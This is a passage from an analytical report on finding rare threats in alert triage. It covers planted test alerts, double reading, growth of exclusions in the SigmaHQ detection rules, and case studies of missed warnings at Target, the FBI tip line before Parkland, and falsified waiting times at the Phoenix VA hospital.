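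Few other remedies have worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues add that showing people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at didn't help.

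Planting a third more items adds a lot of work. In the worked example's queue of 500, it would mean 167 planted alerts and 28 more hours of review a day. If analysts improved as much as the students did, they would find about half an attack more each day, or one for every 320 planted alerts they reviewed. That is still far more efficient than raising the recall floor from 95% to 99%, which takes about 4,000 reviews per extra attack before any loss from dilution. In a random audit, planting on this scale would increase the total number of reviews. The improvement would cut the required sample from about 20,700 to 19,100, but the planted items would bring the total to 25,500.

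Measuring recognition by planting alerts takes much less work. Fifty planted alerts spread over a year's audit take just over eight hours to review, plus the time to make them. They hardly change the prevalence, so the center would learn how well its reviewers normally do. If it plants many more, the measured rate applies only while the heavy planting continues.

#### When the test becomes the target

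Planted items can direct attention away from whatever isn't planted. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of the two letters, detection of the other didn't improve. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had met most often in the tests, but didn't inspect more shapes overall. A center that plants only familiar attacks could therefore improve its score on those without its analysts getting better at noticing new ones. Planting varied attacks should help, though they can't include kinds that nobody has thought of.

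Reviewers can also learn what a test looks like. A guide by CREST, a British security research center, warns that planted images may not yet look real enough to change people's sense of how common threats are. This problem is harder with security alerts, because an analyst who opens a planted alert will search the logs for related activity. If that activity hasn't been planted too, the alert may look fake or harmless. If reviewers caught 95% of planted attacks but only 60% of real ones, a security team that relied on the test results would stop its audit after 15,000 clean reviews when it needed 23,700.

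Incentives make this worse, because US airport screeners must take remedial training if their monthly results on planted images fall below a standard, which gives them good reason to learn the images. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't, but detailed performance data are classified. GAO (2016), the US government's audit office, recommended that the screening agency collect complete data on tests of its X-ray operators and analyze the data nationally.

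The planted alert must also never set off a real response. Evans and colleagues waited until a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report before revealing that the mammogram was a test. A security center could similarly reveal a planted alert when an analyst tries to disable an account. CREST says that short bursts of planted images, spaced further apart, work as well as a steady supply. Bursts would be easier to schedule, but the rapid fading in *Looks Fine to Me* is a reason to test them on alerts first.

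### Second readers and shorter sessions

Two reviewers who each recognize 70% of attacks will together catch 91% if their errors are independent and either can escalate. Errors usually aren't independent. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people who searched certain displays twice missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, against 6.8% expected by chance. A different person might do better on the second search. Becker and colleagues report mixed results on whether double reading reduces the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases was no more sensitive than double screening.

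Double reading may still be a good use of a fixed budget. With the 98% score, reading the top 500 alerts once finds about 6.4 attacks a day if reviewers recognize 70% of the attacks they read. Reading the top 250 twice finds 7.7 if errors are independent, and 6.9 if both readers miss the same attack twice as often as chance predicts. This comparison doesn't count the extra false alarms from the second reading. But in a random audit, the center should read more alerts once each instead of fewer alerts twice. Double reading would need 15,600 clean alerts, or about 31,300 readings, while single reading would need 20,300.

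The rule for combining reviewers' opinions matters as much as the number of reviewers. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analyzed an experiment in which students classified blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. Once most reviewers miss an attack, adding voters makes a majority less likely to catch it.

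Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labeling app, where a fifth of the unlabeled cells were cancerous. Individuals missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells, majorities of nine missed 28%, and a neural network trained on the majority labels missed 24%. Misses fell to about 9%, with 3% false alarms, when users gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and the researchers corrected those probabilities using images whose answers were known. But each label took nine opinions, and a third of all reviews were of the known images. At that rate, a center's 50 random checks would take 675 reviews a day, more than its entire budget.

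Short sessions have the weakest evidence. US airport screeners spend at most 30 minutes at a time on X-rays, but Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) found it unclear where the limit came from and proposed experiments to test it. Breaks may help with wandering attention, but they don't make targets more common. At ten minutes per alert, a 30-minute session covers only three alerts, so the worked example's 500 reviews would fill about 167 sessions. If each change of reviewer took five minutes, the center would lose about 14 hours a day.

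## Long-run records and case reports of suppressed alerts and gamed targets

A security team can also shorten its queue by editing the rules that raise alerts. If a backup program keeps setting off a rule, the team can add an exclusion so that the rule ignores that program. This is often sensible, but an excluded event never becomes an alert, so random checks of closed alerts can't find it.

Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of about 3,100 detection rules that feeds many commercial and open-source products. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, about 5.4 additions per withdrawal. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended with more than they started with and 37 ended with fewer. The average number of exclusions per rule also rose, from under 0.1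 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so growth in the collection doesn't explain the increase.

### How the study counted exclusions

A Sigma rule lists conditions that an event must match and, often, exceptions that stop the alert. Dhananjeyan and U wrote software that compared each version of a rule with the next. It recorded an addition if the exceptions grew and the rule gained no new matching conditions. The second requirement excluded cases where a maintainer extended a rule to new events and added an exception to keep the extension usable. In 31% of the additions, the maintainer only added a value to an existing list, which a comparison of the rules' structure would miss.

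One of the researchers then labeled 120 changes by hand. Of the 58 supposed additions that the labeler could classify, 48 were real, which implies about 1,360 real additions instead of 1,642. The labeler couldn't classify 27 of the 120 changes, and nobody else repeated the labeling. Maintainers' notes offer some independent support. Maintainers gave reasons such as "false positive" or "noisy" for 31% of the additions that the researchers could match to a single note, compared with 3% of changes that neither added nor withdrew exclusions.

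To measure how long exclusions last, the researchers followed each one from the day somebody added it, using a standard statistical method that accounts for the shorter history of recent exclusions. After three years, 86.7% were still in force. In an earlier study of the same rules, maintainers who reversed a change took a median of 114.5 hours to do so. That median leaves out every change that nobody reversed, much as analysts' records leave out the attacks they never saw, so it can make correction look faster than it is.

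About half of the withdrawals came within six months and three-quarters within a year. Dhananjeyan and U suggest that people review a rule when it raises alerts, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would have prompted a review. This is plausible, but most exclusions may also have been correct, and people may have noticed the bad ones early. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because its data cover changes to rules, not what the rules missed on any network.

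One example fits the less innocent explanation. A maintainer excluded whole folders of installed software from a rule and left a comment asking users to replace those folders with the exact programs they needed. The exclusion has not changed in three and a half years, and anyone who copies the rule without reading the comment copies the exclusion too.

### No sign of extra care for the only rule

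An exclusion matters more if no other rule covers the same attack technique. Dhananjeyan and U found 71 exclusions on rules that were the only ones in the collection for some technique, and 63 of those (89%) were still in force. Where several rules covered the technique, 1,093 of 1,268 exclusions (86%) were still in force. There was no significant difference in how long the two groups lasted (p = 0.49).

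Their conclusion that nothing in the process accounts for the consequences goes further than the data allow. The smaller group had only eight withdrawals, so by a rough calculation its true withdrawal rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.7 times the rate in the larger one. Maintainers may also have written exclusions for those rules more carefully, which this comparison doesn't measure. Still, there is no evidence here that anyone rechecked the riskier exclusions earlier.

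By the study's classification, an intruder with no special privileges could meet the conditions of 64% of the exclusions that depend on file locations, and so exploit them. The rules and their exclusions are public. Dhananjeyan and U observed no attackers and don't claim that anyone has used these exclusions.

A public rule collection is also a limited guide to private practice. SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to complaints from many organizations, while a company's own team adjusts rules to a single network. That team may add exclusions much faster because it handles the alerts every day, or it may review its exclusions more often. Companies rarely release their rules because doing so would reveal what they can and can't detect.

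Dhananjeyan and U recommend starting with the exclusions that are both broad and easy for an intruder to satisfy, which account for 657 of the 5,336 excluded file locations. At ten minutes each, reviewing these would take about 110 hours, compared with 890 for all of them. They also suggest giving each exclusion an expiry date. The center could also ignore an exclusion for a small random share of events, as payment companies do with blocks. If an exclusion hides 1,000 events a day, letting 1% through would add ten alerts and 100 minutes of review daily, and would give the center a sample of what the exclusion hides.

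### What analysts say about overload

Interviews help explain why exclusions pile up. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), analysts described false-positive rates approaching 99%. Dhananjeyan and U also cite interviews in which 17 professionals at companies that run security for others described adjusting rules as routine and largely undocumented.

The 99% figure is an impression, not a measurement, but the records of one real center make it believable. Yang and colleagues analyzed 115 million alerts from four years at that center. According to Dhananjeyan and U's summary, 27% of the alerts came from failed attack attempts, and 49% came from rules that had correctly matched activity with a legitimate business reason. About half of the "noise" was therefore not a technical error, and somebody had to know the business to see that it was harmless. That knowledge can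 go out of date, for instance when the company stops using software it once excluded.

Analysts may not be able to explain their verdicts. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security center real alarms from that center. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. The 83% is imprecise because only 12 people took part, and it doesn't separate misses from false alarms. The lack of good justifications is the bigger problem for triage, because a later reviewer can't check a closure without knowing what it relied on.

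Managers may not notice any of this. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed managers and analysts at security operations centers and found inherent disagreements between them that could make a center less effective.

### Threats that began as low-severity alerts

Many centers cope with overload by ignoring alerts that their software rates as minor. BetaNews' *Ignoring low-severity alerts risks opening the door to real threats* reports an analysis of more than 25 million alerts by Intezer, which sells AI software that investigates alerts, from its customers' networks. Intezer found that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as low-severity alerts. On endpoints (devices such as laptops and servers), the figure was almost 2%. Intezer estimates that this amounts to about 50 real threats a year for a typical large company.

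Intezer has an interest in persuading companies to investigate everything. If 50 threats are 1% of the total, the typical company would have about 5,000 confirmed incidents a year, so many are probably minor. But a company can't confirm an incident it never investigates, and the true share could be higher elsewhere.

If low-severity alerts account for just under 1% of incidents, a center could close all of them unread and still meet a 99% recall floor. But reading them all might not be worthwhile. Suppose the center gets 100,000 low-severity alerts a year, and 50 of them are real threats. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, with 2,000 reviews for each threat found. That would be worthwhile only if missing a threat is at least as bad as doing about 2,000 needless reviews, or if software can reliably do most of the reviewing.

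Intezer also reports that 1.6% of the alerts for which it scanned the device directly involved an active intrusion, even though the security software had marked the threat as dealt with. Companies would normally consider such alerts resolved, and a center that accepts the software's report as the true label would record them as successes.

### Warnings that people received and closed

Investigators wrote the reports on the next three cases because something had gone wrong, so the reports can show how a warning got lost but not how often this happens. None of them compares one triage objective with another. People made the decisive mistakes in all three cases, so the reports are only indirect evidence about automated triage.

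In late 2013, thieves stole 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), Target's FireEye detection software reportedly sent an urgent alert each time the intruders installed the program that would move the data out. They first installed it on November 30, two days before the data started leaving. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around November 28. The security team didn't act on the FireEye alerts, and Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on December 12.

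The committee's staff relied on news reports and outside experts' analyses, not on a forensic investigation of their own. They don't establish why the team did nothing. The alerts had the generic name "malware.binary", and the staff suggest the team might have taken them for false positives if the system raised alarms often.

FireEye's software could have deleted the malicious program automatically, but Target had switched that function off. Experts quoted in *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the software sometimes flagged harmless data and could halt email and web traffic. The same page describes a similar failure at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, where intruders set off almost 60,000 alarms that staff took for false positives.

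Target's detection software flagged those installations, so a recall figure that assumes staff saw every alert in the queue would count this attack as caught. An outside assessor had also certified in September that Target complied with the card industry's security standard. Better detection software wouldn't have helped, because the center needed enough staff time to investigate urgent alerts and a measure of how many alerts staff had resolved.

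#### The call before the Parkland shooting

On February 14, 2018, a former student killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The FBI had received two tips about him. *Statement of David Bowdich* (Bowdich, 2018), the FBI deputy director's testimony to the Senate, describes what happened to the tips.

In September 2017, someone reported to the FBI an online comment about becoming a school shooter, posted under the future attacker's name. Agents interviewed the person who reported it, decided they couldn't identify the writer, and closed the case in October. On January 5, 2018, a close family friend told the FBI's tip line that the future attacker had bought weapons, wanted to kill people, and might attack a school. The operator searched the FBI's databases, found the closed case, and consulted a supervisor. The tip line then closed the matter without sending it to a field office.

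The January call identified the person behind the name, which the September case had not done. Instead of reopening the old case, the tip line closed the new one as well. Bowdich doesn't say whether the earlier closure influenced the decision, but a triage system that shows reviewers past verdicts risks influencing them in this way. It could reduce that risk by also showing why each case was closed, since failing to identify the writer is very different from finding the threat harmless.

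According to the MSD Public Safety Commission's *Initial Report* (2019), a state inquiry into the shooting, the tip line labeled the call as having no lead value for reasons that remained unclear. Such a label would also keep the miss from showing up in a severity-weighted metric.

The tip line handled about 765,000 calls and 735,000 emailed tips in 2017, with a staff of more than 160. If each employee worked 1,800 hours a year, they had about 12 minutes per tip, and the January call alone lasted 13 minutes. But the call was explicit, and two people considered it before the tip line closed it, so lack of time is at best a partial explanation. Bowdich accepted that the FBI should have done more, but said nobody will ever know whether an investigation would have prevented the attack.

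Afterward, the FBI made it harder to close a tip. It doubled the number of supervising agents who review tips. WLRN (2018) reported that the bureau would also hire at least 62 more people and use speech-to-text software to search for threatening words. The commission says software now scores the written summaries of potentially useful calls against a list of such words. If a call marked as having no lead value contains one, a supervising agent must review it before it can be closed.

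This rule puts the extra work on closures, where a mistake is hardest to notice. If 5% of the 4,100 or so daily tips needed a ten-minute review, the reviews would take about 34 hours of work a day. The rule would have covered a call as explicit as the one in January. It could still fail if a caller describes a threat in unusual words, or if the operator's summary leaves the threat out and nobody checks the recording. Reviewing a small random sample of the remaining closed calls would help show how often that happens.

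### Waiting times at the Phoenix veterans' hospital

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces. It had a goal of seeing patients within 14 days, and managers' reported waiting times counted toward their awards and pay. The hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, reported that new patients waited an average of 24 days for their first primary care appointment. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) checked a sample of 226 of those appointments and found an average wait of 115 days. The hospital's data showed that 43% of the patients waited longer than 14 days, but about 84% actually did. At least a quarter of the patients received other care at the hospital while they waited, such as emergency treatment.

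Staff could shorten a recorded wait by changing its start date. The system counted from the date the patient wanted to be seen, so if a scheduler entered the date of the next free slot instead, the recorded wait was zero. In the VA Office of Inspector General's final report on the case, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), 30 of 79 employees said they had used the wrong date, which produced false zero-day waits. Eleven said they had "fixed" waits longer than 14 days, or that somebody had told them to. A security center has the same loophole if it measures response time from the moment an analyst opens an alert, because an alert that nobody opens never counts as late.

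Other patients were missing from the figures. About 1,400 veterans were on the official electronic waiting list in April 2014, but the inspectors eventually found more than 3,500 others who were waiting and weren't on it. The official list therefore covered less than 30% of the people waiting, which in triage terms left most of the hospital's potential misses out of the denominator. Some of the others were recorded only on printouts, which staff kept in their desks for days or weeks. The hospital hadn't started measuring these patients' waits, and the inspectors warned that they might never get an appointment.

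The sample of 226 appointments exposed the false dates but could not reveal the missing patients, who had no appointments to sample. The inspectors found them by comparing the official list with separate records of people who had asked for care, including enrollment requests and referrals from other clinics. One enrollment report listed 1,138 veterans who had waited an average of 200 days, and only 53 of them were on the official list. A triage center can make the same comparison if it keeps a count of incoming items that neither the filter nor its managers can edit. Comparing the totals takes little analyst time, but someone still has to investigate any missing items.

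The harm done by the false figures is harder to establish. The inspectors examined the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died. They could not say conclusively that the delays had caused the deaths.

By August 2014 the inspectors had opened investigations at 93 sites and found that manipulation of waiting times was prevalent throughout the VA system. Staff at some facilities had canceled requests for specialist consultations without a proper clinical review, which is much like closing alerts unread. The inspector general had issued 18 reports on scheduling problems since 2005, yet in 2013 the VA waived the requirement that hospital directors certify each year that they followed the scheduling rules. After the Phoenix findings, the VA removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts. This reduced the incentive to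 falsify dates, but staff still had to find the patients who were on no official list and get them appointments.
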